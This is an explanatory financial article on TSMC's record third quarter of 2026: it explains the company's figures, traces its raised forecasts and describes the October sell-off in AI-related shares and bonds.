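# TSMC's record third quarter of 2026 and its forecast of up to 61% sales growth

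## What TSMC makes and how to read its quarterly figures

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, reported on October 15, 2026 that its July to September revenue was 50.9% higher than a year earlier in Taiwan dollars and 41.2% higher in US dollars. It forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the last quarter of the year (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). The top of that range is 61% above revenue in the same quarter of 2025. AI shares were falling sharply at the time, so investors read the report as evidence of whether demand for AI chips was holding.

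### Making chips that others design

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It sells no chips under its own name, which it describes in its annual report for 2025 as a commitment since its founding in 1987 never to compete with its customers. Many customers own no factories and depend on a foundry to make everything they sell. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and 75% of its revenue came from companies headquartered in North America.

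Two customers accounted for more than a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025. One contributed 19%, up from 12% the year before, and the other 17%, down from 22%. TSMC does not name them, but Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies the first as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the second as Apple. For 2026, analysts' estimates from January, reported in MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026), put Nvidia at about 22% and Apple at about 18%. These percentages are rough because the estimates imply total sales of about $150 billion for the year, and TSMC will probably exceed that, having taken in roughly $123 billion in the first nine months.

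AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI accelerators (chips for training or running AI models), also relies on TSMC. So do the large cloud companies that design their own accelerators. Google, for example, designs its accelerators with help from the chip company Broadcom. This range of customers is a large part of why investors watch TSMC so closely. If a cloud company buys fewer Nvidia processors and uses more of its own, Nvidia loses sales, but TSMC probably makes the chips either way.

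TSMC's share of AI chip production is hard to establish. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a newsletter article from April 2026, puts its share of the advanced logic chips in AI servers at more than 90%, but gives no source. (Logic chips do the computing; memory chips, which TSMC does not sell, store the data.) TSMC does not make every AI processor, and analysts pressed it that month about Samsung's work on processors for Groq and Tesla.

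Market share figures for chips of every kind are better documented. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC at a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, as 蘇 reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). TSMC's own figure for 2025 is only 40%, because it counts a much wider market that includes packaging, testing and companies that make chips they design themselves.

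### From order to revenue

A customer such as Nvidia designs a chip for one particular TSMC manufacturing process and cannot simply take the finished design to another foundry. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July that about five years pass between choosing a technology and producing chips in volume, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Customers share their product plans during that time, so TSMC has a fair idea of what they will want long before it starts making the chips.

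Production begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that will hold many copies of the chip. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer, which takes roughly three to four months for the most advanced chips, by the industry's rule of thumb. The wafer is then cut up, and advanced packaging joins several chips closely together in one unit. TSMC's main packaging method for AI accelerators is CoWoS, which combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to its annual report. Packaging and testing add some weeks, and more if there is a queue. In July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

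TSMC records revenue at delivery. Customers pay about a month later on average, judging by the 29 days of sales they owed TSMC at the end of June.

TSMC's accounts also provide a rough check on manufacturing time. At the end of June the company held 87 days of inventory, so its stock of materials, unfinished wafers and finished goods equalled 87 days of production costs. Unfinished wafers are counted only at what TSMC has spent on them so far, which lowers the figure relative to the actual production time, while including raw materials and finished goods raises it. The start of production on a new process had also just added seven days. Still, TSMC would be unlikely to hold 87 days of inventory if it could turn orders into chips in a few weeks.

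The stages from blank wafer to finished accelerator take perhaps four or five months in total. The accelerators in TSMC's revenue for July to September therefore began as wafers roughly between February and June, and buyers decided to order them even earlier. That revenue wouldn't show whether buyers changed their minds in September.

The same is largely true of the forecast. On October 15, eleven weeks of the fourth quarter remained. A wafer that TSMC had not started by then was unlikely to ship as a packaged accelerator before the new year, so a forecast for the quarter is mostly a count of work already in the factory. It can still be wrong if TSMC has production problems or customers delay deliveries. If cloud companies cut their orders in October, most of the effect on TSMC's revenue would come in 2027.

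TSMC's quarterly revenue can include AI accelerators that are not yet in use. After TSMC delivers an accelerator, somebody still has to build it into a server and install the server in a data center with enough power to run it. Wei said in July that the company was checking the progress of AI data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. That is somewhat reassuring, though the seller is doing the checking.

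### What the figures count

TSMC divides its sales in two ways, by manufacturing process and by use.

The first breakdown is by process node, or generation of chipmaking technology. The node names (7-nanometer, 5-nanometer, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, from oldest to newest) are labels and do not measure any part of the chip. TSMC calls 7-nanometer and newer nodes "advanced technologies". In the second quarter of 2026, these brought in 77% of wafer revenue: 3% from 2-nanometer, 30% from 3-nanometer, 33% from 5-nanometer and 11% from 7-nanometer. Wafer revenue is what TSMC earns from processing wafers. It excludes packaging and other services, so it is smaller than total sales.

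In the second quarter, AI server chips were filling the 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines, according to TrendForce, cited in 蘇's report. The first revenue from 2-nanometer, the newest node, arrived that quarter just as suppliers were stocking up for new iPhones, so much of a jump in 2-nanometer sales may come from phones rather than AI. AI also creates demand for chips made on much older processes. Data centers need large numbers of power-management chips, which Wei said in July were in short supply.

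The breakdown by use is also easy to misread. High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 66% of total revenue in the second quarter, smartphones 22%, the Internet of Things (connected devices such as smartwatches) 5% and cars 4%. HPC includes more than AI chips, though news reports often treat the two as the same. TSMC describes it as covering PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations, and heise online's *Chip manufacturing* defines it as every processor and graphics chip from the notebook class upward, which includes laptop processors as well as Nvidia accelerators.

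The HPC category is still useful for following changes. TSMC expected PC shipments to fall in 2026 and server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage, so AI is by far the most likely reason HPC revenue rose 20% from the first quarter to the second. But HPC's 66% share of revenue is only an upper limit on the share from AI processors.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production. Operating margin is the share left after research, administration and selling costs as well. In the second quarter, TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% and its operating margin was about 60%. Net profit is calculated after tax and includes gains from outside the business, which can distort comparisons. In that quarter, TSMC gained NT$63 billion from selling and revaluing shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker.

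Capital expenditure is spending on factories and equipment that will be in use for years. TSMC subtracts it from profit gradually, as depreciation, rather than all at once in the quarter when it pays. A new process lowers the gross margin at first, even when demand is strong, because the machines are new and expensive and output is still small. Years later, when the machines are fully depreciated, the same process becomes very profitable. An analyst cited by TechSoda expected the equipment for the 3-nanometer process, in production since 2022, to reach that point by 2027. The 2-nanometer process was at the start of this cycle in autumn 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the quarter's lower gross margin to it.

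TSMC also publishes a capital budget, which is its expected range of capital expenditure for the calendar year. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so the budget reflects TSMC's view of demand much further ahead than the quarterly forecast does. That view is still a prediction, which TSMC's customers helped to form.

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own results. TSMC gives ranges for the next quarter's revenue, gross margin and operating margin, and forecasts revenue growth for the full year.

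### Dates and currencies

Companies on the Taiwan stock exchange publish provisional sales around the 10th of each month, as 박 noted in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). On January 9, TSMC reported December revenue of NT$335.00 billion, down 2.5% from November and up 20.4% from December 2024, according to insideHPC's *TSMC Reports December 2025 YoY Revenue Up 20.4%* (2026). The first change is sequential, measured against the previous period, and the second is year-over-year, measured against the same period a year earlier. One can be negative while the other is positive, as in this case.

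Year-over-year revenue growth varies widely from month to month. According to TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026), it was 17.5% in April and 67.9% in June. Demand did not change dramatically in between, and June's revenue was only 6% above May's. June's growth rate was high because revenue in June 2025 had been low. Growth for April through June combined was about 36%.

TSMC publishes its full quarterly results in the middle of the month after the quarter ends, which in 2026 meant July 16 for the second quarter and October 15 for the third. On the same day it holds a call at which the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, presents the results and guidance, Wei discusses demand, and both take questions from analysts. The quarter's revenue is already public by then. KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* reported that TSMC published its September sales,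 and with them the third-quarter total, on October 8. A week later investors learned the profit, the margins, the split of revenue by node and use, the capital expenditure and, most importantly, the forecast.

TSMC reports its results in Taiwan dollars because it is a Taiwanese company and keeps its accounts under Taiwan's rules. But its customers mostly pay in US dollars, so a revenue forecast in US dollars depends on how many chips TSMC expects to deliver and at what price, not on the exchange rate.

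The exchange rate affects margins whichever currency is used, because many of the costs are in Taiwan dollars. At NT$32 to the US dollar, $1 billion of sales is worth NT$32 billion, so production costs of NT$11 billion leave a gross margin of 65.6%. At NT$30, the same sales and costs leave a margin of 63.3%. TSMC therefore states an exchange rate alongside its margin forecasts, NT$32 in July and NT$31.8 in October. The exchange rate also affects growth rates. The Taiwan dollar was weaker in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so sales grew by 50.9% in Taiwan dollars and 41.2% in US dollars.

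## January to July 2026: two raised sales forecasts and a larger capital budget

TSMC began 2026 expecting its revenue for the year to grow by close to 30% in US dollars. It raised that forecast in April and again in July, when it also added $8 billion to both ends of its capital budget range. Investors therefore went into October expecting a strong report.

| Date | Forecast revenue growth in 2026 (US dollars) | Capital budget for 2026 | Main reasons TSMC gave |
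|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion | Strong AI demand; cloud companies asking TSMC directly for capacity |
| April 16 | Above 30% | Toward the high end of $52–56 billion | Rising AI demand; efforts to get equipment sooner |
| July 16 | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion | Demand still rising, including from AI agents; higher equipment prices |

In October, TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast again, to 44%, and left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

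### January: a cautious forecast and a big budget

On January 15, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $33.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025, up 25.5% from a year earlier. Net profit was NT$505.74 billion, above the NT$465.83 billion analysts had expected. Qin (2026), in *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits*, thought the results should calm some of the unease about AI at the time.

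TSMC's revenue grew by 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025, so growth of close to 30% in 2026 would have been a slowdown. It would still have been about twice the 14% that TSMC expected for its industry, according to the transcript of its January call, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei named tariffs and rising component prices as risks, especially for consumer products.

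TSMC was less cautious with its capital budget. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025 and $29.8 billion in 2024. Wei said this money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because new factories take a long time to build. The spending was meant to add capacity in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC would try to get more output from its existing factories.

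This means that the larger budget can't explain why TSMC's sales forecast for 2026 went up twice in the following six months.

### April: a small increase

TSMC (2026) reported on April 16 that first-quarter revenue was $35.90 billion, up 40.6% from a year earlier and just above the top of its forecast range, $35.8 billion. On that day's call, Wei raised the forecast for the year's sales growth from "close to" 30% to "above" 30%. When asked how far above, he promised a more precise number in July, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

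By then, TSMC needed only a small further rise in sales to grow 30% for the year. It expected second-quarter revenue of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion. Counting that and the first quarter's revenue, it would need about $83 billion in the second half to reach 30%. That is roughly $42 billion a quarter, about 5% above the second-quarter forecast.

TSMC had some reasons to be careful. Huang warned that the situation in the Middle East would probably raise the prices of certain chemicals and gases. Expensive memory was already weakening the PC and smartphone markets, though Wei said high-end phones, for which TSMC makes many of the chips, were holding up better.

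Wei attributed the continued growth in AI demand to a shift from AI that answers questions to AI agents that carry out tasks, which need much more computation. TSMC was also pressing its suppliers to deliver equipment sooner, which Wei gave as a reason for steering the budget toward $56 billion. At the shareholders' meeting on June 4, Wei said that customers remained positive about AI, according to The Star's *TSMC boss upbeat on outlook* (2026).

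### July: a much larger increase

TSMC (2026) reported on July 16 that second-quarter revenue was $40.20 billion, up 33.7% from a year earlier and at the top of its forecast range. The company now expected revenue to grow slightly more than 40% for the year.

That forecast already implied a strong fourth quarter. TSMC had sales of $76.1 billion in the first half and expected about $45.2 billion in the third quarter. To grow by 40% over the whole year, it would need about $50 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly 50% more than a year earlier.

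Although new factories take years to build, TSMC could sell more because it was raising productivity, converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, and starting 2-nanometer production in factories it had begun long before. Its prices may also have helped, since it charges more for each new node. The January forecast was probably too low to begin with. Wei said that month that TSMC had tended to be conservative.

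Wei had said since January that customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make. In that situation, higher sales mostly show that the company made more chips, or charged more for them, than it expected, so the raised forecast isn't a direct measure of rising demand. Higher sales do at least show that buyers were willing to take the additional chips.

TSMC also raised its capital budget by $8 billion, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei attributed the increase mainly to growing demand and said customers were pressing TSMC to expand. Wei also said that equipment had become more expensive, without saying how much of the increase this explained, so some of the extra money would buy the same machines at higher prices. *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion to help the U.S* (Chan, 2026) quotes William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who considered the larger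 investment plans essential for keeping up with demand.

### Another $100 billion for Arizona

On the July call, Wei also announced a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona to build advanced packaging plants and factories for 2-nanometer and newer chips. This brought TSMC's planned investment there to $265 billion. The original plan in 2020 was for $12 billion, according to TSMC's website.

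Two analysts asked when TSMC would spend the $100 billion. Wei said there was a plan but no firm schedule, and that the timing would depend on the market and customers' needs, according to LSEG's transcript. The $100 billion is therefore a statement of intent, not an addition to the 2026 budget.

Even the number of factories was unclear. Wei said there would probably be four or more, and agreed when an analyst asked whether that included packaging plants. In *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's development agency, counted four additional chip factories, for a total of ten, plus two packaging plants and a research center.

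Wei said the investment was a response to strong demand from American customers over several years. In a statement published by its standards agency, NIST (2026), the US Commerce Department presented it as a result of the trade deal between the United States and Taiwan announced in January. Under that deal, the United States lowered tariffs on Taiwanese goods and Taiwan promised about $250 billion of investment. Tom's Hardware had already reported a rumor that TSMC might add $100 billion.

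Both explanations are probably partly true. TSMC would be unlikely to plan this many factories if it expected demand to collapse, but it also had political reasons to announce a large number. The pledge is weaker evidence about AI demand than the capital budget, which TSMC expected to spend by the end of the year.

### The forecast for AI accelerators

TSMC rarely says how much it earns from AI. In January, Wei said AI accelerators had brought in a "high-teens" percentage of revenue in 2025, which works out to roughly $22 billion. High-performance computing as a whole accounted for 58% of revenue.

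However, TSMC defines AI accelerators narrowly, as graphics processors, custom AI chips and high-bandwidth memory controllers used to train or run AI models in data centers. The definition excludes CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Wei explained in April that TSMC couldn't tell which server CPUs were for AI. This omission matters more as AI agents spread, because they use CPUs more heavily.

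TSMC also forecasts average annual growth in accelerator revenue from 2024 to 2029. Its earlier estimate was in the mid-40s percent, and in October 2025 Wei said demand was running a little better than that, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. TSMC raised the estimate to the mid-to-high 50s in January 2026, and Wei narrowed it to "toward higher 50s" in April. In July, he declined to give a number and said only that growth would be stronger than TSMC had forecast before. In October, he said the earlier estimate might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

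The January change makes a large difference when compounded. Revenue that grows by 45% a year is 6.4 times as large after five years. At 55% it is nine times as large, and at 58% almost ten times.

In January TSMC also forecast that its total revenue would grow by about 25% a year over the same period, to roughly $275 billion in 2029. If accelerator revenue grew from its 2025 level at the rate TSMC expected, it would reach about $130 billion by then, or almost half of the total.

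By July the forecast for total revenue looked out of date. If revenue grew by 40% in 2026, it would need to grow only about 17% a year after that to reach $275 billion. TSMC had probably not updated the figure, though it may have expected growth to slow markedly.

Outsiders can't easily check the accelerator forecast against AI use. In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked what TSMC had assumed about growth in tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) and about data centers' electrical power. Wei said he had lost track of how many tokens the chips could support because each generation was so much faster than the last. He gave no figure for power.

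### How TSMC checks whether demand is real

In January, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei about fears of an AI bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied. He said careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC.

Wei had spent the previous three or four months talking to customers and to the customers' own customers, mainly the large cloud companies. Nvidia's orders depend on what the cloud companies will buy, so the cloud companies should know before Nvidia does if their plans are changing. Wei said they had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. One told him that AI had improved its social media service and was attracting more users. He also looked at the cloud companies' finances and concluded that they were "very rich".

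TSMC also checked whether the data centers could operate. Wei asked about electricity, and one cloud company told him it had started planning its supply five or six years earlier. TSMC looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems as well, and found no serious obstacle. The cloud companies said the bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

These checks have an obvious weakness because the cloud companies had good reason to sound confident. They wanted more chips, and some had asked TSMC directly for capacity. Their wealth shows that they can pay for what they order, but not that they will keep ordering. It is also weak evidence about companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI computing capacity and often borrow to buy the chips.

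Wei seemed aware that customers can be too optimistic. In July, he said that every customer told the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC makes its own judgment instead of adding up their forecasts. This makes sense when customers compete with one another, because they can't all win the large market shares they may honestly expect. Wei didn't say how much TSMC subtracts from the total, and conceded that its judgment might be wrong.

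An analyst also asked in July whether TSMC would invest in or lend to the companies that ultimately buy AI chips, as some of its customers were doing. Wei said TSMC had not done so. TSMC is therefore not financing its own sales, but some of its orders may still depend on money that its customers have invested in or lent to their own buyers.

Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but was not sure whether it would dip along the way. A dip of a year or two could be consistent with his long-term outlook and still be very costly for investors who bought TSMC shares in October.

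### What TSMC forecast for the third quarter

In July, TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. The midpoint was 12% above the second quarter and 37% above the third quarter of 2025. The company expected a gross margin of 65% to 67%, assuming an exchange rate of NT$32 to the US dollar, and an operating margin of 56% to 58%.

TSMC forecast that its gross margin would fall from 67.7% in the second quarter, despite higher sales. Huang said the rapid start of 2-nanometer production would lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points, and that strong demand and cost savings would offset part of this.

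TSMC's recent forecasts had been somewhat low. Revenue slightly exceeded the top of the forecast range in the first quarter and matched it in the second, and gross margin exceeded its range in both. An investor who had noticed this would have expected third-quarter revenue of at least $45.8 billion and been disappointed by a result in the middle of the range.

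## August to mid-October 2026: record monthly sales while AI shares fell

TSMC's monthly reports showed higher sales in each month of the third quarter than in any month of the first half of 2026, and investors had the quarter's total by October 8. Shares in AI companies began to fall sharply that same week. Investors' worries had little to do with TSMC's chip sales at the time.

### Sales from July to September

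| Month | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from the previous month | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 467.6 | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | 514.8 | +10.1% | +53.3% |
| September | 511.9 | −0.6% | +54.6% |

TSMC published its July revenue on August 10 (TSMC, 2026) and its August revenue a month later. August's revenue was the highest for any month in the company's history, and September's was the second highest, according to *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026).

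These growth rates are more informative than June's 67.9%, which owed a lot to a weak June in 2025. Revenue was fairly steady in the summer of 2025, at about NT$323 billion in July, NT$336 billion in August and, according to TSMC (2025), NT$331 billion in September. The acceleration from 44.7% to 54.6% therefore came almost entirely from higher sales in 2026. A weaker Taiwan dollar helped, since growth for the whole quarter was almost ten percentage points lower in US dollars.

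Analysts credited new smartphones as well as AI for TSMC's sales in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand* (2026), and again a month later in its *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026). Apple had unveiled the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on September 9, with a processor that TSMC makes on its 2-nanometer process. TSMC's monthly reports give only total revenue, so investors had to wait until October 15 for even a rough idea of AI's share.

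By September 10, the quarter looked better than TSMC had forecast. At the exchange rate TSMC had assumed, the revenue range it forecast in July equaled NT$1,427 billion to NT$1,466 billion. July and August revenue totaled NT$982 billion, so TSMC would reach the top of the range even if September's revenue fell 6% from August's.

### The quarter's total, a week early

September's revenue, published on October 8, brought the quarter's total to NT$1,494 billion. At NT$32 to the dollar, that is $46.7 billion, about $0.9 billion above the top of TSMC's forecast range. It was also 2.3% above LSEG's estimate of NT$1.46 trillion, which draws on 19 analysts' forecasts. That estimate was close to the top of TSMC's range, so analysts had apparently made some allowance, though too little, for TSMC's habit of forecasting low.

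TSMC's third-quarter revenue was therefore already known before it reported results on October 15, but the company had given no outlook with the figure. KSL reported on October 8 that analysts expected a third-quarter net profit of NT$740.8 billion, 64% more than a year earlier. By the day of the results, their estimate had risen to NT$746.3 billion, according to 박.

TSMC's shares had closed 1.35% lower in Taipei just before the announcement. In New York, where trading opened several hours later, they fell 3.0% (郑, 2026, *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*) as investors reacted to news about OpenAI.

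### How AI shares fell

The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, set a record on October 6, before AI shares fell. Nvidia's market value came close to $5.8 trillion that day, and AMD's reached a record $1.06 trillion.

On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) was approaching $50 billion. Two months earlier, the press had widely reported $68 billion. US technology shares had opened lower on October 8 and fell further after the report, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, lost 8%.

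South Korea's stock market fell harder. It depends heavily on Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI accelerators. On October 13 its main index, the KOSPI, closed down 5.5%, with SK Hynix down 10.1% and Samsung down 7.4%, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* (2026).

The next day the US government reported that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, more than the 3.6% economists had expected. The yield on the 10-year US Treasury bond, a benchmark for the cost of other borrowing, briefly jumped above 5.32% from less than 5.17%, according to Associated Press' *U.S. stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026). AI companies led the stock market down. Dell, which builds AI servers, lost 11.3%, and CoreWeave's rival Nebius lost 10.1%.

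| | October 8 | October 14 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −8% | −15.5% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | −8.8% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −3.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite (index with many technology companies) | −1.25% | −1.9% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.1% |

On both days, CoreWeave and Oracle, which borrow heavily to build data centers, fell much more than Nvidia, which sells chips for them.

On October 15 the KOSPI fell another 7.6%, bringing its losses over seven trading days to about 20%, according to *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026). The index had been sliding since June and was now about 40% below its peak. TSMC's results did not set off that day's fall. An 8% drop triggered the exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic trading halt, at 12:38 p.m. Seoul time, before 박's report on the results appeared at 3:31 p.m.

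At least four different worries were involved in all this, though news reports often grouped them together as "AI worries". TSMC's results could ease some of them much more than others.

### Chinese memory makers

Competition was part of the concern in Seoul. Chan (2026), in *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off*, linked the October 13 fall to reports of advances at the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which could challenge Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. Micron's shares had dropped 3.9% the day before.

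TSMC doesn't sell memory, so its results had no bearing on this. Cheaper memory might help TSMC, because high memory prices had been weakening the PC and smartphone markets since the spring. Taiwan's main index was down only 1.9% during trading on October 13, and TSMC's shares were down 1.6%.

The Korean market also had local problems. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told Yonhap that Korean chipmakers had finished buying back shares, which removed a source of demand for the stock. By October 15, foreign investors had been net sellers of Korean shares for eight straight trading days. The KOSPI's fall is therefore a poor measure of how worried investors were about AI demand.

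### The cost of borrowing

Another fear was that companies buying AI chips with borrowed money would no longer be able to borrow cheaply. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate in September for the first time in three years, and in the week of October 8 the 10-year Treasury yield reached its highest level in 24 years, according to 凤凰网's *AI股集体下跌，纳指跌1.25%；油价和收益率施压* (2026). Moadel (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* that CoreWeave is especially exposed because it must pay interest right away, while the revenue from its contracts arrives over several years.

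Treasury yields don't fully explain the fall in AI shares on October 14. The 10-year yield jumped that morning but ended the day at 5.19%, slightly lower than the day before, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Nosedives as AI Boosts Consumer Prices*. CoreWeave's shares still lost 15.5%.

The price of CoreWeave's own bonds suggests that investors were worried about the company in particular. In April it sold $2.75 billion of bonds paying 9.75% interest. On October 14 they were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, a price at which a buyer would earn more than 15% a year, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Insuring $1 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $88,000 a year, up from about $55,000 at the end of June.

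The lower price gives an idea of what lenders would charge CoreWeave for new bonds, though the interest it pays on the existing ones stays the same. Borrowing $2.75 billion at 15% would cost about $410 million a year, compared with about $270 million at 9.75%. David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many of these companies had borrowed for fairly short periods and couldn't refinance at 15%. Craig Manchuck, who manages bond investments at Osterweis Capital Management, described a worry that CoreWeave had borrowed too much too fast. CoreWeave replied that its backlog of orders more than covered its debts and that it was confident in its funding.

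Stephanie Link of Hightower Advisors considered the trouble in the bond market mostly "contained" to the weakest borrowers, and the figures support that. Companies with very low credit ratings had to pay 12.7 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, up from 9.0 in early May. The average for all companies rated below investment grade was only 3.2 points.

TSMC's third-quarter sales were almost useless for judging this problem because they reflected decisions buyers made when money was easier to raise. Most of the accelerators in those sales began as wafers between February and June, and in April CoreWeave could still borrow easily enough to increase the size of its bond offering.

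The fourth-quarter forecast was a little more useful because it might have shown whether customers were already delaying deliveries. But a steady forecast wouldn't have proved that CoreWeave and Nebius could keep buying. While accelerators are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to somebody else if a debt-laden buyer drops out. TSMC would probably notice only once there were too few other buyers for the chips.

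### Whether AI spending would pay off

Even with cheap loans, AI might not earn enough to justify its cost. The report on OpenAI strengthened fears that heavy AI spending was getting harder to justify, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen überwiegend tiefer, Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026). Wheatley wrote that many investors had already doubted that demand for AI would be strong enough.

OpenAI's revenue matters to chip companies because many of them depend on its plans. 郑 listed some connections. Broadcom was developing a custom chip with OpenAI and had reportedly held early talks about raising $50 billion of debt to help pay for such chips. Nvidia owned shares in OpenAI and was reportedly considering guarantees for $250 billion of data center financing. AMD had agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it bought AMD's chips.

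TSMC makes chips for all three of those companies, so it would lose sales if OpenAI had to buy less from everyone.

The new revenue figure was weaker evidence of a problem than the fall in share prices suggests. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Wheatley that the $68 billion included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's figures, while the $50 billion was net. Much of the gap could therefore come from accounting rather than lost customers. OpenAI also told investors of 77% growth in its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Still, anyone who had used $68 billion to estimate how much computing OpenAI could afford had reason to lower the estimate.

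TSMC's results could not show whether AI spending would pay off, because TSMC gets paid whether or not a chip makes money for its owner. Strong sales show that customers are still willing to spend, but also raise the amount that AI companies will have to earn back. Wei could add only what the cloud companies had told him about their own returns.

### Whether AI shares were too expensive

A healthy company's shares can still be overpriced. Wheatley called the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic "sky-high", and 郑 noted that OpenAI was under pressure to justify the $852 billion valuation investors had given it in March.

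Rising interest rates can lower share prices even for companies with no debt, because investors value distant profits less when safe bonds pay more. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $61 today if investors want a return of 5% a year, but about $56 if they want 6%. This affects AI companies more than most, because so much of their expected profit lies years ahead. 凤凰网 reported that Ross Mayfield, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, thought the stock market had been resilient but that even a small further rise in long-term yields would weigh on it more heavily.

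TSMC's shares had risen 64.5% in 2026 by October 8. That was roughly in line with third-quarter profit, which analysts expected to be 64% higher than a year earlier, though well above the 39.3% growth in revenue that TSMC (2026) reported for January through August. A higher profit or a strong forecast would make TSMC's share price easier to defend, but would reveal little about what OpenAI or CoreWeave was worth.

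Some analysts thought the selling had gone too far. Yun Jung-in, who runs Fibonacci Asset Management Global in Singapore, told Lee the fall was a chance to buy selected Korean shares. South Korea's financial authorities also called it excessive. Han expected the third-quarter results to be another test of whether leading companies could calm fears about AI, as they had in the second quarter.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print circuits onto wafers, had reported its results on October 14. Its revenue rose 47%, slightly less than analysts expected, and its earnings rose 127%. It raised its forecast for the fourth quarter and warned that it would struggle to meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Its shares fell 3.9%.

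## The third-quarter results of October 15

TSMC published its third-quarter results at about 1:30 p.m. in Taipei, roughly two hours after the trading halt in Seoul. Investors had known the revenue for a week, so the main news was net profit, which rose 68.7% from a year earlier to NT$763.06 billion. 박 reported that it was the sixth record quarter in a row.

| | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change from Q2 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 |
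|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 1,494.24 | 1,270.38 | 989.92 | +17.6% | +50.9% |
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 46.72 | 40.20 | 33.10 | +16.2% | +41.2% |
| Gross margin | 66.4% | 67.7% | 59.5% | −1.3 points | +6.9 points |
| Operating profit (NT$ billion) | about 877 | about 766 | 500.69 | +14% | +75% |
| Operating margin | 58.7% | 60.3% | 50.6% | −1.6 points | +8.1 points |
| Gains outside the business (NT$ billion) | 34.59 | 95.83 | 24.68 | −64% | +40% |
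| Net profit (NT$ billion) | 763.06 | 706.6 | 452.30 | +8.0% | +68.7% |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 29.43 | 27.25 | 17.44 | +8.0% | +68.7% |

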